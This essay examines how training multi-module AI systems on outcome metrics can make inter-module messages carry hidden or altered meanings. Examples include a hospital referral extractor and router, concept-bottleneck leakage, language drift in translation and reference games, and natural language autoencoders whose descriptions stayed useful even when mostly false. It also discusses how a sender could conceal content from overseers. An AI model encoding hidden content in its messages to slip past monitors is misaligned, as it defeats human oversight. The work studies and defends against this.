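# Keeping the messages between AI modules true to their specification when the system is optimized for outcomes

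## What a module interface is and how its messages can change meaning

Many AI systems consist of several models that pass messages to one another. For example, one model might search for documents, another summarise them, and a third write an answer from the summaries. A module is a component with its own job. An interface is the agreed channel and format for messages from one module to another, and its specification states in writing what each part of a message should mean.

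Developers increasingly tune whole systems at once. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) surveys 26 methods for doing so and defines them all as changing the system to maximise the average of a performance metric, which depends on the system's final answer and on reference data such as the correct answer. A metric that scores the final result is an outcome metric. It does not measure the messages between modules, so if the answers improve when a message starts to carry something other than its specified content, the method keeps the change. Engineers have tried to prevent this with strict message formats, limits on message size, automatic rewording, barriers to the training signal, and audits.

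Developers divide a system into modules partly to control it. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu et al., 2025) describes systems in which each module passes on only a structured output, such as a search query, and keeps its intermediate text local. A developer then knows which inputs each module receives and can test each one alone. Both benefits are lost if the search query also carries information that no reader would recognise.

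Consider a hospital that receives referral letters from family doctors. One module, the extractor, reads each letter and fills in a record with four fields:

- urgency, a whole number from 1 to 5: how soon a clinician should see the patient, going by the clinical facts in the letter
- body system, one of 12: the part of the body that the complaint concerns
- confidence, from 0.00 to 1.00: the extractor's estimate of the probability that the urgency and the body system are both right
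- a note of at most 200 characters: clinical facts that the other fields leave out

Another module, the router, receives the record but not the letter, and picks one of four queues: same-day assessment, a two-week clinic, the routine list, or written advice to the referring doctor. On this interface, the extractor is the sender and the router is the receiver. The developers have a set of past letters, each labeled with the correct queue, and the outcome metric is the share of letters that reach that queue.

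The specification here is less precise than it looks. Kästner, Kang and Apel point out in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that in conventional software, a specification determines whether an output is right or wrong for a given input. Machine-learned components rarely have such a specification, because people disagree about the correct output and nobody expects a model to be right every time. Two nurses may disagree over whether a letter deserves a 3 or a 4, and no one can check a confidence of 0.83 against a single letter. A field's meaning can therefore shift some way before anyone could show that a particular record is wrong.

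### Repurposing, plain error and concealment

Repurposing occurs when the sender or receiver uses a message to convey something other than its specified content. Suppose the hospital sends almost all patients from one remote practice to the two-week clinic, because that clinic does every test in a single visit. The right queue then depends partly on the practice. The extractor has read the practice's name in the letterhead, but the record has no field for it.

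If the developers train the extractor on the outcome metric, it may begin to report urgency 4 for this practice's letters when the clinical facts support only a 2. The router then sends more of these letters to the right queue, and the score rises. Urgency now partly means "comes from the remote practice", and a nurse who reads the record will think the patient is sicker than the facts support. This is repurposing by the sender, which puts extra content into the message.

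The receiver can change a message's meaning even if the sender stays the same. Suppose the remote practice still faxes its letters. Faxes are hard to read, so the extractor reports a lower confidence for them, as the specification requires. A router trained on the outcome metric can learn that a confidence near 0.6 goes with the two-week clinic. The router is then using confidence to identify where a letter came from, and its accuracy will drop when the practice buys a scanner and its letters become easier to read. Inspecting the extractor would not reveal the problem, because the extractor still fills in every field as specified.

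Researchers have studied both forms most closely in concept bottleneck models. These classifiers have two parts. The first predicts named concepts from an input, usually an image, and the second predicts the label from those concepts alone. The concepts are an interface whose specification is that each value should reflect only whether its concept is present. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the sender's side with a classifier of celebrity photographs that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", because the team name helps to predict the label "male". *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes the receiver's side. When concept values are probabilities or raw scores, the label predictor can use any information they happen to contain about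 other concepts or the label.

A module can make an error without changing what its messages mean. Kästner and colleagues discuss an image-captioning system with three modules: a detector that looks for 1,000 common objects, a language model that writes 500 candidate sentences about the objects found, and a ranker that picks the best sentence. Given a photograph of a cake made of nappies, the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had reported a blender with low confidence, the language model had accepted "sitting" as something a blender does, and the ranker had chosen the sentence despite the weak detection. No module did its job perfectly, and it is hard to say which one caused the mistake, but the messages kept their meaning throughout, including the detector's report, which still meant that it had detected a blender with low confidence.

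Tuning on the outcome metric tends to remove errors of this sort because they lower accuracy, but it strengthens repurposing, which raises accuracy. The distinction is not always clear, though, because a receiver can learn the pattern in a regular error. If the extractor always underrates the urgency of faxed letters, a trained router may correct for it, and a 2 then means something different on a faxed letter than on an e-mailed one.

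Repurposing requires only that some variation in the messages happens to correlate with better scores and that tuning preserves it. To conceal something deliberately, the sender would also have to represent what its overseers check and choose messages that get past them. A countermeasure that breaks up accidental patterns may do little against a sender that searches for a way around it, so evidence about repurposing does not necessarily apply to concealment.

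Either kind of repurposing will show up in the outcome metric only as an improvement, if at all. Debole and colleagues note that such extra information, called leakage in concept bottleneck research, is hard to detect because it does not directly harm performance. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), a study of language-model agents that exchange internal states instead of text, reached the related conclusion that overall task scores do not show how the messages contribute to the result.

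### Surplus information

Information theory offers a measure of what a message carries beyond its specified content:

I(M;Y|S) = H(Y|S) − H(Y|M,S)

M is the message, here the whole record as the router receives it. S is the specified content, what the record ought to convey about this letter. Y is the right outcome, here the correct queue. H stands for entropy, the average uncertainty about something, in bits, and the vertical bar means "given". I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The surplus information is how much more an observer who already knows the specified content can learn about the correct queue from the record as sent.

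*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage by the same formula, with the predicted concepts as M, the true concepts as S and the label as Y. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead uses the model's own concept predictions, rounded to yes or no, as S. Under the first definition, a mistake in the predicted concepts that happens to go with certain labels counts as surplus, while under the second, only what the rounding removes can count.

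*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* defines task leakage more simply, as the predicted concept containing more information about the label than the true concept does. Under this definition, lost information can offset added information. If a record garbled the body system and added the identity of the practice, the two changes might cancel out, whereas I(M;Y|S) would still reflect the addition.

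The surplus has an upper limit, which follows in two steps. Mutual information is symmetric, so one can also count it from the side of the message:

I(M;Y|S) = H(M|S) − H(M|S,Y)

Here H(M|S) is the uncertainty about the message that remains for someone who knows the specified content, and H(M|S,Y) is what remains once that person also learns the right queue. Next, the record can take only a finite number of values, so neither entropy can be negative. Dropping the subtracted term can therefore only leave the result the same or make it larger:

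I(M;Y|S) ≤ H(M|S)

For a sender that follows the rules, H(M|S) measures how freely it can choose among the messages the rules allow for the same specified content. If S fully determines the message, H(M|S) is zero. The surplus is then also zero, because it is a mutual information, which cannot be negative, and it cannot exceed H(M|S).

For example, suppose the specification requires the confidence to be accurate only to the nearest tenth, so 0.81 and 0.82 are equally acceptable. In a group of letters with identical specified content, half belong on the routine list and half in the two-week clinic. The extractor sends 0.81 for the routine letters and 0.82 for the clinic letters. An observer who knows S has one bit of uncertainty about the queue before seeing the record and none afterward. The surplus is therefore one bit, equal to the free choice the extractor used.

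In *Beyond tokens*, Liu (2026) applies the same kind of limit to ordinary text. A token, the word or word-piece that a language model emits at each step, can carry at most about 15 to 17 bits about the model's internal state, because that is the maximum entropy of a choice from a typical vocabulary. A choice among four queues takes only two bits, so even a short free-text note has ample room to encode it.

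The zero case of the bound applies only if S determines the message the sender actually sends. Without a check on the content, a specification that allows only one correct message does not guarantee this, because the sender can violate it. The extractor that reported urgency 4 for a clinical 2 violated its specification, and its messages varied with the practice even though the specification left no choice.

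The measure also does not show how the receiver uses a message. In the fax example, the specification requires the lower confidence, so it belongs to S, and an observer who knows S learns nothing more from seeing it in the record. The surplus is zero, yet the router still treats the confidence as a sign of the document's origin. A surplus of zero therefore rules out extra content in the message, but not a receiver that exploits accidental patterns in the specified content. Where there is a surplus, the formula gives the amount a receiver could learn from it, whether or not the current router uses it.

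Free choice alone creates no incentive to repurpose a message. If the specified content already determined the right queue, H(Y|S) would be zero and a surplus could add nothing. Makonnen and colleagues likewise point out that concept bottleneck models assume the concepts contain everything in the input that bears on the label, and that leakage occurs where this assumption fails. The incentive therefore comes from a gap in the specification. Adding a field for the referring practice would be one remedy, and probably the best where developers know what is missing, but often they do not. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* observes that, in some cases, restricting the label predictor to the named concepts can substantially reduce accuracy, so closing the channel without filling the gap may make the system less accurate.

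### How outcome pressure reaches an interface

A message's meaning can change most directly when a gradient passes through it. The gradient describes how a small change in each of a neural network's weights would alter the final error, and training uses it to adjust the weights to reduce that error. If the message consists of continuous numbers, the calculation can run from the queue decision back through the record and into the extractor, which then learns to write whatever numbers help the router. *Learning to Communicate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to language-model agents that exchange key-value caches, the internal numbers a model stores for text it has already processed, and trains the exchange itself. With one 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition was 50.0% for both a single model and agents that exchanged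 text, and 76.7% for agents with the trained channel. That is a difference of eight problems, but the method also matched or beat the text-based agents on the other five benchmarks reported for that model.

Yu and colleagues describe the update in two ways that do not quite agree. In their formal account, the gradient reaches every agent, but in their overview of the method, it changes only a small set of added weights in the last one. This affects what kind of repurposing to expect, because training can change what senders write only if the gradient reaches them. If it stops at the last agent, it can only change how that agent reads what it receives. A cache also has no specification to depart from, and Liu lists its opacity to human readers among the drawbacks of such channels.

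Written messages normally interrupt the gradient because picking a word is a discrete choice. Developers can also interrupt it deliberately with a stop-gradient, which keeps one module's training signal from flowing back into another. A shared reward still links the modules' training in both cases. In the procedure of Ziems and colleagues, the system runs several times on the same input, a metric scores each run as a whole, and every module call in a run receives that run's score. The procedure compares this score with those of matching calls in the other runs, then raises or lowers the probability of all the tokens in the module's output together. If it were applied to the referral system, the last digit of the confidence would receive as much credit for a correct queue as the urgency did. A penalty keeps each module's word probabilities close to the original model's, but it doesn't measure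 whether messages follow the specification. In the experiments, all the modules shared one set of trainable weights, so each update could alter both how messages were written and how they were read. Performance rose by 7% on average over the untrained systems.

Optimization pressure can also act through prompts, with every weight frozen. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimizer that runs a system on a few tasks and shows a language model the transcript, the score and any written feedback. The language model then rewrites one module's instructions, and the new version joins a pool of candidates if the score on those tasks improves. In one example, the module's starting prompt was a single line that asked for a `query` given a question and a summary. The optimized prompt is a page long. It instructs the module to infer which broader entity the first search missed, and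 gives a query about the population of the Madeira archipelago as a model. The field kept its name, but its content changed considerably. This change is a welcome improvement, and it is written in plain English. But the optimizer kept it because it raised the score, and an instruction to mark letters from the remote practice as urgent would pass the same test. The pressure is not weak, since the method beat reinforcement learning by 6% on average across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer runs.

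Selecting a module by the system's results can change what its messages mean, even when nobody optimizes the messages. Suppose the hospital's developers train ten extractors that differ only in their random starting points, using clinical labels alone, and deploy the one that gives the best queue accuracy with the existing router. Some of the ten will by chance have quirks in their confidence values that the router can use, and the developers are more likely to pick one of those. Agrawal and colleagues' optimizer ends with a similar step, returning the candidate with the best average score.

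The last route is learning from interaction history. Lee and colleagues describe how DSPy, a programming library for such systems, runs a system many times, saves transcripts of successful runs and adds them to the modules' prompts as examples to follow. Anything the messages in those runs have in common, intended or not, becomes a pattern to imitate, and this can happen without changing the weights. A deployed router with access to a log of past records and their correct queues would see similar examples every day, and could pick up the fax pattern without a training run that a developer could inspect.

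### Where the concern arose

In AI safety, the question goes back to Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler proposed that very general AI capabilities could come from a large collection of services, each built for a bounded task, without a single all-purpose agent. Part of the attraction was that developers could oversee such a system by shaping and monitoring the information that flows between components, even if they never understood the inside of a neural network.

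Two of Drexler's arguments apply directly to interfaces. The first is that a component cannot pass on information that it does not have, "regardless of how internal communications are encoded". The second is that a service trained to serve other services might perform unknown tasks, but competition for resources would exclude tasks that were both resource-intensive and irrelevant to the system's objectives. Both arguments seem right, but neither rules out repurposing. The extractor has the letterhead, and encoding it in a spare digit uses almost no resources and serves the objective. Drexler anticipated this general kind of problem and called for further study of unintended behaviour that might emerge when services are coupled.

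Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised Drexler's report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, on LessWrong that year. Shah accepted that services with clearly defined channels would probably come first, but expected more integrated systems to replace them gradually, since training a system end to end tends to work better than assembling it from parts. Drexler disagrees in the report, arguing that components trained in depth for one job generalise better and are useful in many systems.

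A commenter with the username jvmncs asked why services could not remain separate and still train one another. For example, a language-modelling service could supply its internal representation to text classifiers, a keyboard's auto-correction and a translation service, and each would send its errors back to improve the shared representation. Shah broadly agreed, but named opacity as the main problem. The representation would become more specialised to the services that used it, "becoming less interpretable to humans". The services would stay separate, but people would lose the ability to read what passed between them. Shah and jvmncs were reasoning from how such training works, and neither pointed to a system in which this had happened.

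## What happens to text messages when sender and receiver are trained on the outcome

An outcome metric does not reward a sender and a receiver for keeping the usual meanings of words. The meanings of text messages can therefore change during training, even though text looks safer than the internal representations that Shah and jvmncs discussed, because anyone can read it and its words already have meanings. Since 2019, researchers have taken pairs of models that communicated in ordinary English, trained them together on a shared result, and measured how much their English changed.

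### Why the outcome does not fix the meaning

Suppose the extractor in the referral system began to write 1 for the most urgent patients and 5 for the least urgent, and the router began to read the scale in the same reversed order. Every letter would still reach the same queue, so the outcome metric would not change. But a nurse who read the records would mistake the most urgent patients for the least urgent.

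The same holds for any consistent exchange of messages. Let s(o) be the message that a sender writes for an input o, and r(m) the action that a receiver takes on a message m. Let π be any one-to-one relabelling of the messages, such as a swap of two words. If the sender applies π to everything it writes and the receiver reverses π before acting, the action is

r(π⁻¹(π(s(o)))) = r(s(o))

which is the action the pair took before. With n possible messages there are n! such relabellings. All of them earn the same score, and only one leaves the messages as the specification defines them.

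Because of this symmetry, nothing keeps the meanings fixed, but the symmetry does not explain why training would change them. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyses the smallest possible case. A sender sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue". A receiver sees only the message and presses a red or a blue button. The correct button is red for a triangle and blue for a square.

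Call p the probability that the sender uses "push red" for a triangle, and likewise "push blue" for a square. Call q the probability that the receiver presses the button that the message names. The pair succeeds if both follow English or both reverse it, so the probability of success is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

This reaches its maximum of 1 at p = q = 1, and also at p = q = 0, where "push red" means blue.

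Gradient training changes p in proportion to q − ½, and q in proportion to p − ½, so each agent moves toward the convention the other favours. The sum p + q therefore changes in proportion to p + q − 1. If the sum starts below 1, it keeps falling, and Jacob and colleagues prove that the receiver then always ends with the reversed meanings.

This can happen even when the receiver starts out mostly right. With q = 0.6 and p = 0.2, q at first falls three times as fast as p rises. Once q drops below ½, p also begins to fall, and the pair ends up with a perfect score but with the meanings of the words reversed. A real vocabulary has thousands of words, and a pretrained pair may start on the wrong side of this line for a few of them while handling the rest correctly.

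### Drift in a translation game

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) built a game that let them measure such changes directly. One model translated French image captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. They first trained each model separately on transcripts of talks, then trained the two together on captions that existed in all three languages. In the joint training, the second model learned to produce the correct German, and the first model's reward was the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German. The English captions were not used in this training, so they could serve as an independent check on the messages.

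The check was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases it shares with a reference translation. The sender received the additional rewards in the table. The fluency reward was the log-probability of the English message under a language model trained on Wikipedia articles. The image reward came from a model that matches captions to pictures, and it rose when the message fitted the photograph the caption described.

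| Training after the initial stage | English messages | German output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Receiver only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, on the outcome alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with the image reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with the fluency reward | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with both rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Training on the outcome alone raised the German score by 8 points but lowered the English score by 15. The messages grew so long and repetitive that the researchers had to cap them at the length of the French sentence. For a picture of an old man looking at a table, one message began "a old teaching black watching on the table table table", yet the receiver still produced the German word for "man".

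One trained pair also learned to use "punk" for "child", and did so in 15 of the 35 development examples whose reference caption contained "child", although no training text linked the two words. This is an example of the relabelling argument in a real vocabulary, except that the pair changed one word and left many others alone.

The two extra rewards preserved different kinds of words. Lee and colleagues measured how often the sender produced a word when the reference contained it. The fluency reward raised this share from 22% to 55% for the word "to", but nouns rose only from 38% to 39% and verbs from 17% to 18%, while adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. Adding the image reward brought nouns to 43%, verbs to 26% and adjectives to 33%. A fluency reward therefore mostly repairs grammar, and a fluent message can still have the wrong content. The researchers give the example of a sender that means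 "2 elephants and 1 lion" but writes a grammatical sentence about democracy.

Part of the benefit depended on the fluency model's training text. With a fluency model trained on image captions, the English score reached 25.05. Adding the image reward raised it to 26.24, close to the 27.18 measured before joint training.

The constrained pairs also translated into German better than the unconstrained pair did. The drifted code was therefore a poor solution that training happened to find, and keeping to English did not hurt performance in this game. The researchers suggest that the constraints helped by narrowing the search. A good English caption also contained nearly everything the German translator needed. The result may not carry over to tasks where the specified content leaves out something useful, as it does for the remote practice's letters.

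### Three types of drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three ways trained messages can depart from human language. In the paper's game, a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick the scene described.

Structural drift is a loss of fluency and grammar, which the researchers measured by the probability that a general language model assigned to each message. A speaker tuned on reward without a language penalty produced strings such as "it is camping camping".

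Semantic drift is a mismatch between the literal meaning of a message and the scene it describes. For example, one speaker used "tree" to refer to the ground. A model that estimates the probability of a caption given the target image can detect some of this drift.

Pragmatic drift is the difference between what a person would take a message to mean and what the trained listener takes it to mean. The researchers estimated it by comparing how often people and the trained listener picked the right scene. On hard examples, a speaker and listener that invented their own code from scratch succeeded 98% of the time, while people who received the same messages were right half the time, which is chance. A speaker that learned captioning and the game together reached 94% with its own listener and 71% with people.

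To test whether pragmatic drift could occur without the other types, Lazaridou and colleagues let a speaker choose only among up to five captions that people had written for the target image, so every message was fluent and true. When training adjusted only the choice of caption, the trained listener succeeded 88% of the time and people succeeded 92% of the time. When training also adjusted both agents' image-processing networks, the listener's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

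In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess, but the listener chose correctly. Training had apparently given the message an additional meaning, which the researchers could not identify. They suggest it might have referred to a yellow hat, or even to the brightness of the picture.

This is surplus information by the formula above. A choice among five true captions can carry up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, but picking one of two scenes requires only one bit. The message would still pass a test of grammar or truth.

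### Relearning the language, and sharing it across tasks

Two further remedies keep the outcome metric and change the conditions of training. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, start from a pretrained sender and receiver, called the students, and repeat four steps:

1. Copy both students. The copies are the teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the outcome for a limited number of steps. Their scores improve and their messages begin to drift.
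3. Have the teacher sender write messages for a set of inputs, and train the student sender to imitate them, again for a limited number of steps.
4. Train the student receiver on the outcome while the student sender stays frozen, so that it learns to read the new messages.

The updated students then start the next round. Imitating a drifting teacher is expected to reduce drift because a learner that sees limited examples picks up regular patterns more easily than irregular ones. This idea comes from research on how human languages pass from one generation to the next. In most rounds, a general language model did assign higher probability to the student's messages than to the teacher's. In a simpler game with an artificial language, the student copied the teacher's full word probabilities. The more steps it spent on this, the worse its language became, which supports the idea that incomplete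 copying is what filters out irregular patterns.

Lu and colleagues tested seeded iterated learning on the translation game, passing an approximate gradient through the sender's choice of words. Ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Capping message length reduced the drop in the English score to 6.0 points. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its initial level.

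An older remedy mixes examples from the original training data into joint training. With a small share of old data, the German score was nearly the same, but the English still drifted. Larger shares stopped the drift and gave slightly better English than the new method, but lowered the German score by 0.9 to 3.6 points.

The procedure protected against drift only while it was in use. When the researchers switched to ordinary joint training after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, the English score began to drop sharply each time while the German score kept rising. Drift also persisted for rare words. The procedure has no access to the correct meaning of a message, so a departure from that meaning that is regular and easy to learn could presumably survive the copying.

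Jacob and colleagues add pressure from other tasks. Return to the two buttons, and add a second task in which a triangle calls for blue and a square for red. This task has its own sender, but both tasks share one receiver. Write p₁ and p₂ for how often each sender uses "push red" for a triangle. The second task reverses the effect of the sender's habits on the receiver, so q now changes in proportion to

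(p₁ − ½) − (p₂ − ½) = p₁ − p₂

If both senders start with the same habits, their shared bias cancels and the difference is zero. As long as q is above ½, the first sender gains by using "push red" for triangles more often, and the second by using it less often. This makes the difference positive, so q rises. The receiver therefore never adopts the reversed meanings, whatever habits the senders started with. The proof covers only agents with one adjustable number each, and it assumes identical senders and a receiver that starts with q above ½.

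A more realistic test used a strategy game in which one model, the instructor, issued instructions such as "build spearman", and another, the executor, controlled the units. Both had learned from 5,392 games in which people played these two roles. The instructor could choose only from the 500 most common human instructions, so grammar could not drift, but the executor could still change how it responded to them.

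Training on wins alone had this effect because spearmen were slightly stronger than swordsmen overall, so an executor that built spearmen when told to build swordsmen tended to win more. Unlike a neutral swap of words, this misreading itself improved the score. It resembles the router that learns to treat a low confidence value as a sign of a fax.

The researchers compared an executor trained on the original rules with one shared by three instructors under three sets of rules. For each unit type, they measured how often each executor built something other than the unit named in the instruction, then added up the rates. The total was 2.98 for the single-task executor and 1.98 for the shared one, so training on several tasks reduced drift by about a third in a game with richer language than two buttons. Paired with an instructor that had learned only from human play, the shared executor won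 60.7% of games and the single-task executor 48.4%. Tripling the single-task executor's training raised its win rate to 59.2%, so additional experience explains much of that gap but not all.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers reported a much larger experiment with the same basic structure in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). They trained pairs of language models, called natural language autoencoders, to put another model's internal states into words. These states, called activations, are long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model reads, and people cannot interpret them directly. One model in the pair, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the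 description and tries to rebuild the activation. The description is a message between two modules, and it is meant to explain what the activation represents.

The outcome metric, however, covers only the reconstruction:

L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

Here h is the original activation, z is the description that the verbalizer wrote for it, R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt, and E is an average over many activations and descriptions. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

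1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, nothing in this objective requires the description to be readable or to have any connection with the activation's meaning.

In each training step, the verbalizer writes descriptions for a batch of activations and receives a higher reward when the reconstruction error is smaller. The reconstructor is trained to predict the activations from the same descriptions. No gradient flows from the reconstructor into the verbalizer, so the reconstructor influences the verbalizer's training only through the reward.

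Two measures kept the text close to English. First, the researchers began with supervised training. They cut off passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features that a language model would probably use to predict what came next. They trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists. This stage alone typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. Second, the joint training that followed penalized the verbalizer for moving its word probabilities far from those of a reference model, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The final systems explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

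The supervised start mattered a great deal. In early experiments without it, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the outcome metric, variance explained, continued to rise. This is an example of language drift in a modern language model.

The researchers then looked for hidden content in the readable versions. They reworded the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, and passed the results to the reconstructor. These changes would have destroyed any information hidden in the verbalizer's exact wording or ordering. The variance explained fell only slightly, and this drop did not grow over training. The researchers used rewording as a test, but it can also serve as a permanent defence.

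Another experiment gives independent evidence that the words kept their ordinary meanings. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description of its activation to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's internal state. When the added difference was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, although this worked only about half the time. If the pair had privately swapped the meanings of its words, the edit would not have had the effect that its ordinary English meaning predicts.

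Two other rewrites substantially lowered the variance explained, and the drop may have grown late in training. One shortened the description to two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing contradictory claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute the drop to the information these rewrites delete and do not regard it as clear evidence of hidden content. That explanation is convincing for the shortened version but less so for the coherent one, because the reconstructor made use of contradictory claims that cannot all be true.

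Their study of false claims raises the same issue. The descriptions often made false claims about the text the model was reading, though usually on the right theme. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims that fitted the theme did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, so the false claims that fitted the theme carried usable information. Rewording the descriptions, even in French, would not expose this because it would preserve the false claims.

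Writing quality declined steadily over training, which did not surprise the researchers because they had not rewarded it. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat. The descriptions became more useful for predicting known facts about the activations, though some gains were small. On one classification test, the Opus 4.6 version improved from 83% to 86%. The researchers expect that enough further optimization would make the text degenerate, but they did not observe this in their runs.

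### A start from false statements

Later in 2026, other researchers used the released code to train the same kind of autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. They changed only the examples used in the initial supervised training. In one version, every example ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Joint training removed this sentence from all descriptions in fewer than 100 of its 780 steps. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a constant sentence uses some of them without helping the reconstructor. Outcome training removes content that doesn't improve the score.

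The outcome was different when the extra content was useful. In another version, the researchers told Claude to make every statement in the examples false. For a passage advertising a workshop on a Latin American textile craft, the example claimed that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After the supervised stage, this autoencoder explained 0.33 of the variance, compared with 0.61 for a normal one. Joint training closed most of the gap, bringing the scores to 0.68 and 0.70. Yet when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the autoencoder's descriptions of 1,000 new passages, it still rated 99.3% of the claims implausible, meaning untrue of the passage. The plausible share had risen only from 0.08% to 0.7%.

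A receiver can therefore learn to decode falsehoods almost as well as statements that begin as honest guesses. It is less certain how much of the information the false claims carried. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about that last word explained 0.67 of the variance. A few accurate details may have carried most of the information, or the false claims may have varied with the passage in a regular way that the reconstructor learned to exploit. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, but in either case messages that were almost entirely false still scored well on the outcome metric.

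The two studies had different results on whether training makes the claims less true. Anthropic found a roughly constant rate of false claims, whereas in the Qwen autoencoder with a normal start, the plausible share fell from 21% to 7.6%. The difference may come from the models, the measures of truth, or both. Anthropic's descriptions could also be more than three times as long. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and judge only claims that could be checked against the text. The Qwen study divided whole descriptions into claims, gave partial credit, and scored nonsense as zero, so less coherent prose could lower its figure even if the intelligible claims stayed equally accurate.

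The variance explained is a poor guide to accuracy. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder explained 0.61 of the variance, less than the Qwen version with a normal start, but its claims were more accurate. They were true 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Of the factors tested, the supervised start had the clearest influence on whether the messages were readable and true. It selected one code among many that would have scored about equally well, and joint training then stayed near that code.

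### Replacing text with vectors

Some developers now treat readable text between models as an obstacle to training. Yu and colleagues, for example, replace it with a trained exchange of key-value caches, whose advantage over text varied by task. With the 8-billion-parameter model described earlier, accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions was 39.9% for a single model, 43.4% for agents that exchanged text and 60.1% for agents that used the trained channel. On a programming benchmark, the trained channel scored 81.5% and text scored 80.7%. The trained channel was fine-tuned (on 210 mathematics problems for the science questions) and the text agents were not, so these comparisons do not isolate the value of sending vectors instead of text.

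Most of the 18 methods in Liu's survey pass embeddings, hidden states or caches from one model to another without training the channel, so no outcome metric has shaped the messages. End-to-end training optimizes the messages for the outcome, and Liu warns that it can also tie the protocol to the data it was trained on.

Either way, developers lose both the transcript and a standard for checking the messages. Every remedy in the translation and image games relied on a language that existed before training. The fluency reward compared messages with ordinary English, the image reward compared them with their literal meaning, and people could take the listener's place to see whether they understood the same thing. Developers can't make any of these comparisons with a cache, because it has no specification.

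For exchanges that people need to audit, Liu recommends sending a short readable statement with the vectors and linking the two cryptographically. The link can show that nobody altered the vectors in transit, but not that they agree with the statement. Liu treats that agreement as a separate requirement.

A natural language autoencoder could in principle translate the vectors for a human reader. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which would limit any such translation. It adds that these distinctions could spread among interacting agents while remaining only partly visible in readable messages. The argument is conceptual, and the paper leaves it to future experiments to establish whether trained models contain such distinctions. The paper also describes an autoencoder's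 reconstruction quality as a measure of how much information survives translation into language. In the Qwen experiment, nearly as much information survived in descriptions that were almost entirely false, which suggests a more practical difficulty.

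## Typed schemas and validation

A program can check a typed record against part of its specification, which it can't do with a cache. Developers write a schema that lists each field of a message, its type and the values it may take. For the referral record, the schema would turn the types and limits in the specification into rules, such as requiring the urgency to be a whole number from 1 to 5. A program can apply these rules while the extractor is writing, after it has finished, or both.

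Applying them during writing is called constrained decoding. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, describes tools that compile a schema into a machine that tracks the model's position in the record and blocks every token that would break the format. When the extractor reaches the urgency field, only the digits 1 to 5 remain. If P is the total probability of the allowed tokens, each allowed token t now has the probability

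p′(t) = p(t) / P

The ratio between the probabilities of any two allowed tokens therefore stays the same. If an extractor was nine times as likely to write 4 as 2 for a letter from the remote practice, it still is.

Some rules can be checked only after a record is finished. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, points out that the standard schema language for JSON, a common text format for such records, cannot express a rule that two fields must agree. Verma ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models through a three-step pipeline that stated each schema in the prompt and validated every output. After a failure, the program added the error message to the prompt and retried up to three times. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) recommends the same kind of loop, with a fixed limit on retries, after which a person or a stronger model takes over.

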